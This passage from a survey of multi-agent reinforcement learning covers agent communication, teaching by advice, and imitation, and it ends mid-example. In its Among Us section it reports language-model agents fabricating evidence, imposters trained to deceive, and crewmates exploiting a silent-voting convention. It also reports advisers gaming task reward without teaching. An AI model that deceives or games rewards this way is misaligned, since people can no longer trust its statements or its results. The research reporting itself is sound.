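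Targeting does not reduce the number of messages. If 20 cars all broadcast to one another twice per step, they deliver 760 messages per step. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that computing a relevance score for every pair of agents takes substantial extra computation, both in training and in use. The weights are also never exactly zero, so an opponent always receives a little of every message.

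An agent can avoid both problems by deciding whether to send a message at all. In a predator-prey task where the prey also had a channel but benefited from staying silent, Das and colleagues combined TarMAC with IC3Net, a method that learns this decision from reward. With ten agents, episodes took 41.7 steps on average, compared with 52.4 for IC3Net alone. *When to Communicate* (2026) proposes replacing IC3Net's learned decision with a rule based on how much the agents' beliefs about the situation differ. It also cites a finding by Hill and colleagues that messages with a partly designed structure outperform fully learned ones as environments become more complex.

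### Communication between separate networks

The cars in the TarMAC experiments shared one policy network and had a central critic. In *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, Artaud and De Silva (2024) asked whether agents can still learn to communicate if each has its own policy and message networks and learns only from its own errors.

In the obvious design, no gradient passes between agents, so agents never learn what messages to send. An agent's value estimate depends on the messages it receives, which other agents' networks produce, and its own messages affect only the other agents' estimates. Its message network therefore receives no gradient, and the network's weights stay at their random starting values.

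Pina and colleagues solved this by also feeding each agent's message into that agent's own policy network. The agent's own error then trains its message network, while the agent treats incoming messages as fixed data. The message network therefore learns to summarise what is useful to the sender. This should help the receiver if both agents need the same kind of information, but the sender gets no direct feedback on whether its messages help.

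In one test, four predators on a seven-by-seven grid had to catch two prey. The team earned 20 points for each catch, lost 0.4 per step, and lost another 3 whenever a predator attacked alone. Agents failed to solve the task without communication, and larger policy networks did not help. When they could communicate, they earned positive returns, even with fully separate networks. In a StarCraft battle of three units against five, communication made almost no difference because agents could learn to win without it.

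### Messages that correlate with behaviour but do not affect it

If adding a communication channel raises the reward, the agents are probably using it. Researchers also often look for patterns in the messages, but this can be misleading. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does.

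In one experiment, two agents exchanged symbols and then chose actions in a game whose payoff tables both could see. When the tables stayed fixed, the agents never learned to communicate, because each could adapt directly to the other's usual action. When the payoffs were drawn at random every round, the messages became informative about the sender's next action.

Lowe and colleagues measured this relationship by *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most about 0.69 with two actions. They then changed parts of the system to find out where the relationship came from:

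| Condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets a random symbol instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Messages remained just as consistent when they never reached the receiver, so the agents cannot have developed this consistency in order to communicate. It came from the network's design, in which the action and message outputs shared layers. Those layers learned to separate situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different actions.

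To test whether a receiver is listening, one has to hold its situation fixed, replace the message with another and measure how the receiver's action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues call this measure the *causal influence of communication*. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89 per cent of the games with two actions and in 99.9 per cent of those with eight. The messages added little because the receiver could already predict its partner's action from the payoff tables.

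Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test. A network may fail because it has never received an empty message, even if the messages it received in training were meaningless. An intervention should therefore use messages the receiver could actually get. Lowe and colleagues' version measures only the receiver's next action, so it would miss a message that affects behavior only several steps later.

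### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues turned causal influence into a reward for the sender. When agent k sends message m, it earns

$$c_k=\sum_{j\ne k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j|m,s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j|s_j)\,\big]$$

The first distribution gives agent j's action probabilities after the actual message, and the second averages over the messages that k could have sent. D_KL measures how much they differ. If j would go north half the time on average but does so 90 per cent of the time after this message, k earns 0.37. If j ignores the message, k earns 0.

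This reward trains only the sender's choice of messages. The listener chooses actions to maximise its ordinary reward and can ignore useless messages, so a sender should gain lasting influence only if its messages help the listener.

Jaques and colleagues tested five agents in two grid games where apples are worth 1 each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, they grow back more slowly if agents pick too many. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training:

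| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic, no messages | 89 | 485 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for actions, no messages | 190 | 1,073 |

The first two rows differ in both the channel and the influence reward. In a fairer comparison, agents with a channel but no influence reward learned more slowly and earned less for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages only on the influence reward, leaving out the reward from apples.

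The listeners seem to have benefited from the messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents whose actions depended more on messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was rare, exceeding its average on fewer than 10 per cent of steps.

The last row of the table shows that agents don't need a separate channel to communicate. In one Cleanup run, an agent trained to influence others through its actions learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Its movements therefore signaled to another agent that there was an apple outside that agent's view.

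The algorithm needs the listener's action probabilities to calculate the reward for messages, but an independent learner cannot see them. Jaques and colleagues also let agents predict one another's actions with a learned model, but tested this only with influence through actions, not through messages. They warn that their agents had a reason to be honest because they met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would lose its influence. A sender that meets each listener only once does not have this reason.

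### Agents that already share a language

Language models do not have to invent a code, so in the speaker-and-listener model above they begin with x and y far from zero and avoid the slow start. The speaker and listener still have to give each message the same meaning.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language models a six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden from each model. Their two maps together showed the whole maze, and they had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The mistake was not obvious at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order.

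The opening message made a large difference. When OpenAI's o3 worked through a maze with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if its partner did, where 1 means reaching the goal. o3 tended to begin by defining a coordinate system and asking for the missing squares. A single opening message from o3 also improved the results of two weaker agents that then finished the maze on their own. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

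Some systems let language models exchange internal vectors instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) contrasts this with earlier reinforcement learning, in which small networks usually learned their messages and policies together. Language models already have rich internal representations, and the difficulty is aligning these between models without damaging the models' existing abilities.

Further training can also undermine a shared language. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models to play a version of Among Us. Four crewmates try to identify one imposter, who is killing them, and discuss their suspicions before voting. Rewards for winning and completing tasks say little about whether a particular message helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals:

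- For listening, each crewmate learns to predict the imposter's identity after every message, using the correct answer from the game.
- For speaking, a crewmate earns the resulting change in the total probability that living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the speaker earns 0.45.

Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal, since the models already produced coherent messages without a speaking reward.

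If the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak, the agents drifted from English into random text. When all crewmates learned together, they sometimes stayed silent and voted against the only speaker, the imposter. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that also stayed silent. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this convention by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

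The speaking reward depends on whether a message leads others to the right suspect, not on whether it is true, so crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the real imposter. Sarkar and colleagues rewarded the imposters for misleading the crew, and the imposters learned to talk like crewmates and accuse someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. The crew still won between 51 and 56 per cent of games after several rounds of training against such imposters.

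## Teaching: advice and demonstrations from another agent

Teaching aims to help a student act well without further help, whereas a message such as "I am going north" helps the listener only once. Tan's expert hunter taught novices by sending them its recorded captures. In *action advising*, the teacher instead tells the student which action to take in its current state. The student takes that action, observes the result and updates its policy as usual. A Q-learner can treat the advised action as an exploratory one that happened to be good. Teacher and student need the same set of actions, but their senses and learning algorithms can differ.

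### Spending a limited amount of advice

Sending advice can be expensive, and a human student would have limited patience for it. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, therefore allowed a trained teacher to give advice only a fixed number of times. They compared four rules for when to give it:

- *Early advising* uses up the budget in the first states the student meets.
- *Importance advising* saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
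- *Mistake correcting* also requires the student to announce its intended action, and the teacher speaks only if it would choose differently.
- *Predictive advising* does the same without announcements, because the teacher learns to predict the student's action from its past behaviour.

The teacher measures the importance of a state with its own Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

If all actions are equally good, I(s) is 0 and advice would be wasted. Suppose a hunter meets three states in the order below, and its teacher can advise it once. All values are the teacher's estimates:

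| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance | Action the student intends | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey far away | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Prey close by | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Prey in a corner | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Early advising uses the advice in the first state and gains 0.05. Importance advising with a threshold of 0.5 uses it in the second state and gains nothing, because the student already intended to take the best action. Mistake correcting with the same threshold uses it in the third state and gains 0.60. Without a threshold, mistake correcting would have used the advice on the trivial mistake in the first state.

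Torrey and Taylor's main test was the arcade game Pac-Man, with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, or about half the steps in one well-played game. They tested two kinds of agent. One used 16 simple features of the maze and learned to score about 2,600 points. The other used seven carefully designed features and reached about 3,800. When teacher and student both had the simple features, all four rules sped up learning. When both had the better features, mistake correcting worked best, and early advising was the only rule that brought no significant gain.

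Even a weaker teacher could help. Students with the better features learned faster from teachers with the simple features, but only when the teachers used mistake correcting or predictive advising. The students went on to outperform their teachers. No teacher in these tests slowed its student down.

In a second task, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 100 pieces of advice, mistake correcting and importance advising had small advantages. Predictive advising did less well than in Pac-Man because the teachers correctly predicted only 44 to 59 per cent of the students' actions. Guessing at random among the three actions would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

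These comparisons somewhat favour the more selective rules. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one, whereas early advising has no threshold to tune. The students' Q-values also started low. If they had started high, a student would have turned to untried actions before repeating the advised ones.

### Advising while still learning

A team that starts from scratch has no expert, but one agent may already know a situation that is new to another. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let every agent be both student and teacher, with one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it. An agent that has visited a state n times asks its teammates for advice with probability

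$$P_{ask}=1.5^{-\sqrt n}$$

A teammate looks up the same state in its own records and answers with probability

$$P_{give}=1-2.5^{-\sqrt n\,(\max_a Q-\min_a Q)}$$

where n and Q are now the teammate's own. (The constants 1.5 and 2.5 are the settings from the experiments.) If several teammates answer, the student follows the majority, and if none does, it explores as usual. A student always asks in a state it has never seen, but only about 20 per cent of the time after 16 visits. A teammate with 100 visits answers 60 per cent of the time if its best and worst actions differ by 0.1, but only 9 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.01. A second version of the method uses visit counts alone, for teammates that don't have Q-values.

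The test was a simulated football game in which three attackers learned to score against a skilled goalkeeper. Each budget was 1,000, and the table compares how often the teams scored over 5,000 training episodes, averaged over 50 runs:

| Method | Compared with no advice | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and Q-values | Better from about episode 1,400 to the end | Less than 40% used |
| Visits only | Better from 1,400 to 1,900 and after 4,000 | Not all used |
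| Torrey and Taylor's importance rule | Worse from about 100 to 750, then no different | All used by about 750 |
| Sharing successful episodes, as Tan's hunters did | Better from 600 to 800, then no different | All used after 80 |

The importance rule failed because the teachers were overconfident. A trained teacher's Q-values differ because some actions are better, but a half-trained agent's may differ because one shot happened to go in. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single goal can raise the Q-value of "shoot" from 0 to 0.1, ten times the threshold of 0.01 used here. Multiplying the gap between Q-values by √n makes the agent wait for more experience before it gives advice.

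The importance rule also did harm in two further tests. When students also announced their intended actions, the rule's budget lasted longer, but this only led to more bad advice. After episode 2,700, the team did significantly worse than under the same rule without announcements, and its final performance was also lower. When one of the three attackers had prior training, the rule still slowed early learning because the two novices continued to give bad advice. However, da Silva and colleagues used a single low threshold, and a higher one might have prevented some of the damage.

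Episode sharing failed because it used its budget too early. Each transition used one unit, so 1,000 units covered only about ten successful episodes. Early on, the few goals came mostly from quick long shots, and the teams did not find a safer way to score until around episode 700. The shared episodes therefore probably showed a style of play that the agents later needed to give up.

### Learning how to teach

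The rules so far determine when to advise, but the teacher always recommends the action it would take itself. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn both when to advise and what to recommend. In their algorithm, LeCTR, each of two agents has one policy for the task, one for asking for advice and one for giving it. The asking policy takes the agent's observation and Q-values as input. The advising policy takes the student's observation and Q-values, plus the teacher's Q-values for the student's situation, and outputs either one of the student's actions or no advice.

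Training alternates between two phases:

1. The agents learn the task from scratch, helped by the current asking and advising policies.
2. The asking and advising policies learn from rewards for the progress that the student made after each piece of advice. This phase uses a central critic.

Progress is hard to measure because the change in the team's return after each piece of advice is noisy and requires extra test games. The reward that worked best is 1 for both student and teacher whenever the student's own value estimate exceeds a threshold, such as a fraction of the value it reaches without teaching.

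Omidshafiei and colleagues tested LeCTR on a repeated payoff game and on two grid tasks, Hallway and Room, where two agents earn 1 by reaching opposite goals. The table shows the average value of the final policies without any advice:

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising by an expert | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance advising by an expert | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
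| Da Silva and colleagues' visit-based rule | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| LeCTR, rewarded for change in return | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| LeCTR, best version | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Expert teachers did worse than no teacher in several cases because the partners need to do different things. An expert that has learned to go left may tell its partner to go left too. In a variant of Room, the two agents numbered their directions differently, so "action 1" meant up for one and left for the other. Importance advising, which had worked well when the numbering matched, then failed completely, while LeCTR learned to advise using the student's numbering. Such differences between agents help explain why many teaching methods work only in restricted settings, as Silva and Costa note in a survey.

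LeCTR leads in the table, but the results there don't include the training of its advising policies, which requires the agents to relearn the task many times. These policies can be reused to some extent. In mirrored versions of Room, advising policies from an earlier task raised the area under the learning curve from 24 to 68. This is a large gain, but the new tasks were almost copies of the old one.

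### Advice that stops working when the teacher leaves

An adviser can raise a student's rewards without teaching it anything. In the repeated game, Omidshafiei and colleagues also trained advisers on the ordinary task reward instead of on the student's progress. The pair's return rose while the advice continued, but students trained by these advisers did poorly on their own. The advisers had learned to always recommend the best action, so the students never explored the alternatives.

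A student may also forget advice because it has followed it only once. Suppose its value for the advised action is 0 and its value for its usual action is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the advised action's value to only 0.1, so the student returns to its usual action as soon as the advice stops. It would need to follow the advice four times before the advised action had the higher value. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, point out that one try is especially unreliable in noisy environments. Their students can reuse earlier advice without asking again, and significantly outperformed students that could not.

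*CCKS* (2026) raises the related objection that overriding the student's choice at all can conflict with the student's own policy and impair its learning. Its agents therefore combine their teachers' recommendations into a score for each action and consider these scores when they choose.

### Weak teachers and misplaced trust

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, tested how accurate and available teachers have to be. A student on a grid pursued a goal that moved among five positions every ten episodes, with a specialist teacher for each position. The student followed all the advice it received. Across 25 combinations of accuracy and availability, with 50 runs each, the method broke down when either fell below about 60 per cent.

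A simple calculation shows why accuracy matters so much here. The teacher's wrong advice was always the worst possible action. If good advice takes the student one step closer to the goal and bad advice takes it one step further away, then at accuracy ω its average progress per step is

$$\omega-(1-\omega)=2\omega-1$$

When the teacher's advice is 60 per cent accurate, the student advances by an average of 0.2 squares per step, so it takes about 90 steps to reach a goal 18 squares away. At 50 per cent, it makes no progress on average. Wrong advice would do less harm if the teacher's mistakes were random or if the student could refuse advice, so 60 per cent is not a general threshold.

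Choosing between teachers is also difficult. In a second experiment, all five teachers had learned to reach the same goal with different reward scales. The student picked the teacher with the highest total of past rewards, and 93 per cent of the time this was the teacher with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for consistency over high rewards, which arises because early failures consist mostly of penalties. But another teacher had an even smaller penalty per step, so penalties cannot be the whole explanation. A rule based on running totals can also keep selecting a teacher that happens to lead early, so the result may reflect the selection rule more than a general tendency of learning agents.

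A teacher's average score is also an incomplete guide. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) found that in Pac-Man the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was important for choosing a teacher. For example, a teacher that scores 3,200 on average with a standard deviation of 1,600 has a coefficient of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for one that scores 3,000 with a standard deviation of 300. The first teacher has the higher average, but some of its good games may be due to luck, which its advice cannot pass on.

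Jarne Ornia, Dyer and Bishop (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, define mathematically how useful an expert's data is to a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. If the learner first studies the outcomes of the expert's choices, the bound on its regret tightens according to the mutual information between those outcomes and the identity of the best action. Even a very successful expert's data is therefore of little use if it doesn't help the learner identify its own best action. They also propose ways for the learner to infer when an expert is ineffective or compromised.

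### Demonstrations and transfer without a fixed expert

Even a good teacher becomes less useful as the student improves. In *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castagna (2025) warns that the teacher's advice can then override better actions the student has found. Castagna's method has no permanent teacher. At each transfer, the agents choose one among them as the source, for instance the one with the best recent performance or the lowest average uncertainty. The others receive some of the source's transitions, such as those where the source is much more certain than the receiver.

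Each agent estimates its uncertainty by training a network to predict the output of a second, random network. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar inputs, so a large error indicates uncertainty. The input is a whole transition, which distinguishes situations more finely than a count of visits to a state. The method matched or outperformed the transfer methods it was compared with in a pole-balancing task, a predator-prey game, simulated football and a ride-sharing simulator. The gains were modest in simple tasks and much larger in complex ones.

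Language-model agents can exchange experience in a similar way. In *XferAgent* (2026), they pass on records of earlier successes and failures. Other agents' results provide a first estimate of how useful a record is until the receiver has enough results of its own. The receiver gets no records if none score above a threshold, which offers some protection against irrelevant experience.

*When and What to Teach* (2026) applies a budget to whole demonstrations, for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The student always tries first. If it fails, the system decides whether to use one of its limited queries to a stronger model. If that model succeeds, the student can train on the pair of failed and successful attempts. This is mistake correcting for whole tasks, and it requires no prediction because the student has already failed.

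A language model can also write demonstrations for agents that are not language models. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, did this for ten simulated cars that each had to cross a city:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo receives the road map and writes a route plan for every car.
2. A program divides the cars into two random groups. One group follows the plans while the other drives by its own policies, and then they swap.
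3. The language model learns which instructions coincided with sharp drops in the other cars' rewards, and which ones the cars' current policies would hardly ever choose. It revises the plans every ten rounds of training.
4. Each car trains separately with PPO on its own trips and on the demonstrations.

The weight of the demonstrations depends on how much they differ from the car's own routes. The intention is that cars imitate at first and rely more on their own experience later. (The published formula also increases the weight of demonstrations as training goes on, which works against this.) The table shows the rewards after training:

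| Training | Orlando | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Revised plans, changing weight | 782 | 1,493 |
| Plans never revised | 628 | 1,103 |
| Demonstrations from a route-cost formula | 443 | 1,061 |
| Revised plans, fixed equal weight | −76 | 689 |
| No demonstrations (independent PPO) | 482 | 865 |

With a changing weight, the cars in Orlando did better than the demonstrations, which earned 685 on average after 50 revisions. Cars with a fixed equal weight did worse than cars that had no demonstrations. Results in Orlando varied widely between runs, but the difference in Hong Kong was several times the standard deviation. Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results with a fixed weight to too little exploration. Another possible cause is that the importance weights are calculated as though the car's previous policy had chosen the plan's actions.

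### Good advice for the wrong partners

Suppose agents meet in a corridor and each keeps left or right. Each earns 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. A teacher from a group that keeps left earns 10 every time. If it advises an agent joining a group that keeps right to keep left, the newcomer earns 0 when it follows the advice and 10 when it keeps right. If the newcomer follows the advice a fraction f of the time, it earns 10(1 − f) on average.

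The safeguards described above would not catch this mistake. The teacher's Q-values differ by 10, the largest possible gap, so importance advising treats the state as critical. Mistake correcting makes the teacher give advice exactly when the student intends to keep right. Under da Silva and colleagues' formula, a teacher that has been in this situation even once answers with probability above 99.9 per cent.

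The weighting in *CCKS* could fail too. It scores each teacher by

$$E=-\,d\,H$$

where d is the difference between the teacher's and the student's learned summaries of the situation, H is the entropy of the teacher's Q-values, and a higher score means more influence. Because the two are multiplied, a teacher that is completely certain scores 0, the maximum, however large d is. A left-keeping teacher with d = 2 and H = 0.01 scores −0.02, and so outweighs a right-keeping one with d = 0.2 and H = 0.7, which scores −0.14.

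The student would eventually learn from its own rewards that the advice was bad, but it would lose 10 on each attempt. The advice would also do no lasting harm if the whole group followed it, because all of them would then keep left. The danger is greatest for a single student whose partners have a different teacher or none.

This failure is still hypothetical, since none of these experiments set out to test a teacher from a group with a different convention. Omidshafiei and colleagues measured a related problem, in which teachers give advice that suits their own role but not the student's. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms lost most of their profit gain with new partners, which shows how specific learned behaviour can be to a partner, but they involved no teaching. A direct test would train two groups until they settled on different conventions, then have members of one group advise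 newcomers to the other.

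## Imitation: learning by watching other agents

Teachers advise a student or prepare demonstrations for it. Most agents in a shared environment do neither, because they are pursuing their own goals, but a learner can still watch them. Suppose a hunter sees another agent cross a swamp to reach a spring. It could use what it saw in several ways:

- *Copying actions.* The hunter takes the same steps in the same places. The standard method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to predict which action the watched agent took in each recorded situation.
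- *Learning from effects.* The hunter notes that the swamp has a firm path, and uses it later to chase prey on the other side.
- *Inferring goals.* The hunter concludes that the other agent wanted water. If it wants water too, it can look for a shorter route. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by searching for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

A clone that makes one mistake can end up in a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make more. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward it loses over H steps can therefore grow with εH², where ε is its average error in the recorded situations. Inverse reinforcement learning reduces this loss to the order of εH, because the learner practises in the environment and experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, εH² is 25 and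 εH is 0.5. However, the method has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward function. Behaviour alone also never determines what the goal was, since any behaviour would be optimal if, for instance, the reward were 0 everywhere.

### Implicit imitation

Price and Boutilier (2011, first published in 2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, developed a method for learning from effects. The observer sees how another agent, the "mentor", moves from state to state, but not which actions it takes. The mentor need not know that anyone is watching. From these observations, the observer estimates the probability T_m(s′|s) that the mentor goes from state s to state s′. It then calculates the value of each state as

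$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\;\;\sum_{s'}T_m(s'|s)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

where T is the observer's estimate of what its own actions do, and R is its own reward function, which it knows in advance. The last sum is the value of doing whatever the mentor does in state s. If the observer can do everything the mentor can, this sum only repeats the value of one of the observer's own actions, so it does not distort the correct values. Early in training, however, it is often the better estimate, because the mentor keeps taking the same action in a given state while the observer divides its attempts among several.

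For example, an observer that has never tried its actions in some square may assume that each is equally likely to lead to any of nine squares, its own and the eight around it. Suppose one neighbouring square is worth 0.9, the others are worth nothing, and γ is 0.9. Each action then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.9 / 9 = 0.09. If the mentor moves to the valuable square nine times out of ten, the sum over the mentor's moves gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. The observer therefore assigns higher values to squares along the mentor's route and tends to move towards them. It still has to work out which action to take, and picks the one whose known results are most like the mentor's.

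In a 25-by-25 maze with a 133-step solution, an observer needed about 20,000 steps to learn a reliable route, while a learner without a mentor needed about 200,000. An observer can also learn from a mentor that has a different goal. In another maze, a mentor on its way elsewhere used a shortcut lined with squares that sent an agent back to the start. Learners without a mentor settled for a long detour. The observer found the detour first and then the shortcut, which almost doubled how often it reached its goal.

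The method can do harm if the observer cannot do what the mentor does. Price and Boutilier tested this with a mentor that could move east and observers that could only move north, south, north-east and south-west. The observers overvalued the squares from which the mentor went east, kept returning to them and often got stuck. The remedy is to test statistically whether any of the observer's actions has the same results as the mentor's action. If none does, the observer ignores the mentor in that state.

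Observers can also be too quick to ignore the mentor. In one task, the mentor crossed a river three squares wide to reach a goal with a reward of 1, and each river square carried a penalty of 0.2. Observers that gave up on the mentor at the river bank never learned to cross, but those that first searched nearby for another way to rejoin the mentor's route did. Learners without a mentor found the goal only once in ten runs.

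Price and Boutilier assume that the agents do not affect one another, which excludes most of the tasks in earlier sections. An observer whose partner differs from the mentor's partner can overestimate the value of the mentor's actions, just as agents that share transitions can overestimate the value of one another's actions.

### Why ordinary learners ignored the experts

Implicit imitation gives the observer a built-in rule for using what it sees. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) asked whether independent learners can discover how to learn from others when they are rewarded only for their own results.

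Their main task, *Goal Cycle*, is a 13-by-13 grid with three identical-looking goal tiles that an agent must visit repeatedly in a set order. The first tile visited always gives a reward of 1. Each later tile gives 1 if it is the correct next one and −1.5 if it is not. After the first tile, a random choice between the other two gives −0.25 on average, so an agent that can only guess does best to stop there. Experts in the same grid pursue their own rewards and have no reason to teach. They turn from red to blue as they collect rewards, so a novice can see how well they are doing.

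Even with experts in view, novices that used ordinary PPO stopped after one tile in every run. Ndousse and colleagues explain the underlying problem with a task in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A novice may watch an expert open the door, but a basic policy gradient method updates the novice's policy by

$$\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,R_t$$

where R_t is the reward the novice itself collects after step t. If it never reaches the goal, every R_t is 0 and so is the update, whatever it has seen. Q-learning has a similar problem. Once all its values have fallen to 0, the network can give the correct output without distinguishing an open door from a closed one.

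Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novice's network to predict the novice's next view from its current view and action. An expert is often part of that view, so the network must anticipate what the expert will do to predict accurately. The network also learns from its prediction errors when the reward is 0. This task does not require the novice to copy the expert, and a novice that gets little reward from following another agent can learn to stop.

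With the added prediction task, most novices did better than the experts they had trained with, although some runs failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, and then followed it. They also did better than imitation learners that had direct access to the experts' observations and actions. Novices that trained alone with the same prediction task still stopped after one tile, so the task helped only because there was an expert to watch. When wrong tiles carried no penalty, novices learned by trial and error instead of watching the expert.

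What the novices had learned carried over to new environments with new experts. Ndousse and colleagues moved them, without further training, to a four-goal version and to two larger grids with walls and a single hidden goal. The novices did much better than agents that had trained alone or by imitation. In the four-goal version, the original three-goal experts kept visiting tiles in the wrong order and earned large negative scores, but the novices could follow the new experts.

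Novices could also become dependent on experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one novice had stopped exploring when it was alone. Ndousse and colleagues copied this agent at that point and trained the copy alone in 75 per cent of episodes. The copy could still follow experts, and on its own it did better than agents that had always trained alone. This remedy is promising, but the published learning curves show only one agent.

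### Imitating within a single episode

Ndousse's novices followed experts but did not learn to remember a route after the expert had left. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to remember the route in *GoalCycle3D*, a three-dimensional version of the task with hills and obstacles. An agent earns 1 for each correct goal and loses 1 for each wrong one. The correct order is chosen at random and can be followed in either direction, so with five goals the chance of guessing it is 2/4! = 1/12. The agent's network does not change during a test, so the agent has to keep whatever it learns from the expert in its memory.

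To measure this, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) and not at all (A_solo), relative to the expert's own score E:

$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{full}-A_{solo}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{half}-A_{solo}}{E}$$

If the expert scores 20, an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20, 10 and 0, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that does equally well without the expert gets 0, so a low value can mean that the agent has learned nothing or that it no longer needs help.

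The training method has several ingredients, and Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them in turn, with ten training runs per version:

| Ingredient | Result without it |
|---|---|
| An expert | The agent avoids the goals and scores about 0 |
| Memory | Scores about 0 |
| An added task of predicting where the expert is | Treats the expert as background noise and scores about 0 |
| Expert disappears at random times | Learns to follow, but cannot continue alone |
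| Difficulty rises as the agent improves | Much worse in complex worlds |

The last ingredient keeps the training tasks just hard enough that watching the expert is still worthwhile. In a simple world of fixed difficulty, agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember, and finally to find the order by experimenting themselves, and CT then fell back towards 0. Agents trained without an expert never learned to do this. Imitation was therefore a step towards independent skill, and the agents eventually outscored the expert, whose programmed route was not quite optimal.

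*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that CT reached 0.85 on new four-goal tasks in empty worlds, with recorded human play as the demonstration. A further test shows that the agents used the demonstration. Both directions around the goals earn the same reward, so an agent that worked out the order on its own would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went in the expert's direction in every cycle it completed.

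The agent also copied bad demonstrations: if the expert took a wrong route, the agent kept following it after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with near-perfect experts, and suggest also training with unreliable experts and experts with other goals. They add that one member of their team provided all the human demonstrations, and that the agent may have memorised a path through space rather than the order of the goals.

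### Copying how a group coordinates

A designer may want to imitate a whole group. Tang and colleagues consider a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers and learns from an expert's past recommendations. If every driver obeys, matching the expert's *value* is enough, meaning that no driver does worse than before. But drivers can ignore the app, so Tang and colleagues also look at *regret*, the most any one driver could gain by departing from the recommendations while everyone else follows them. If regret is 0, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium.

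An imitator can match the expert's behaviour exactly and still have high regret. Tang and colleagues construct a game with two agents and H steps:

1. The expert's recommendations lead both agents along a road with no rewards. The imitator has learned the same recommendations for this road.
2. Agent 1 could turn off onto a side road that never appears in the demonstrations.
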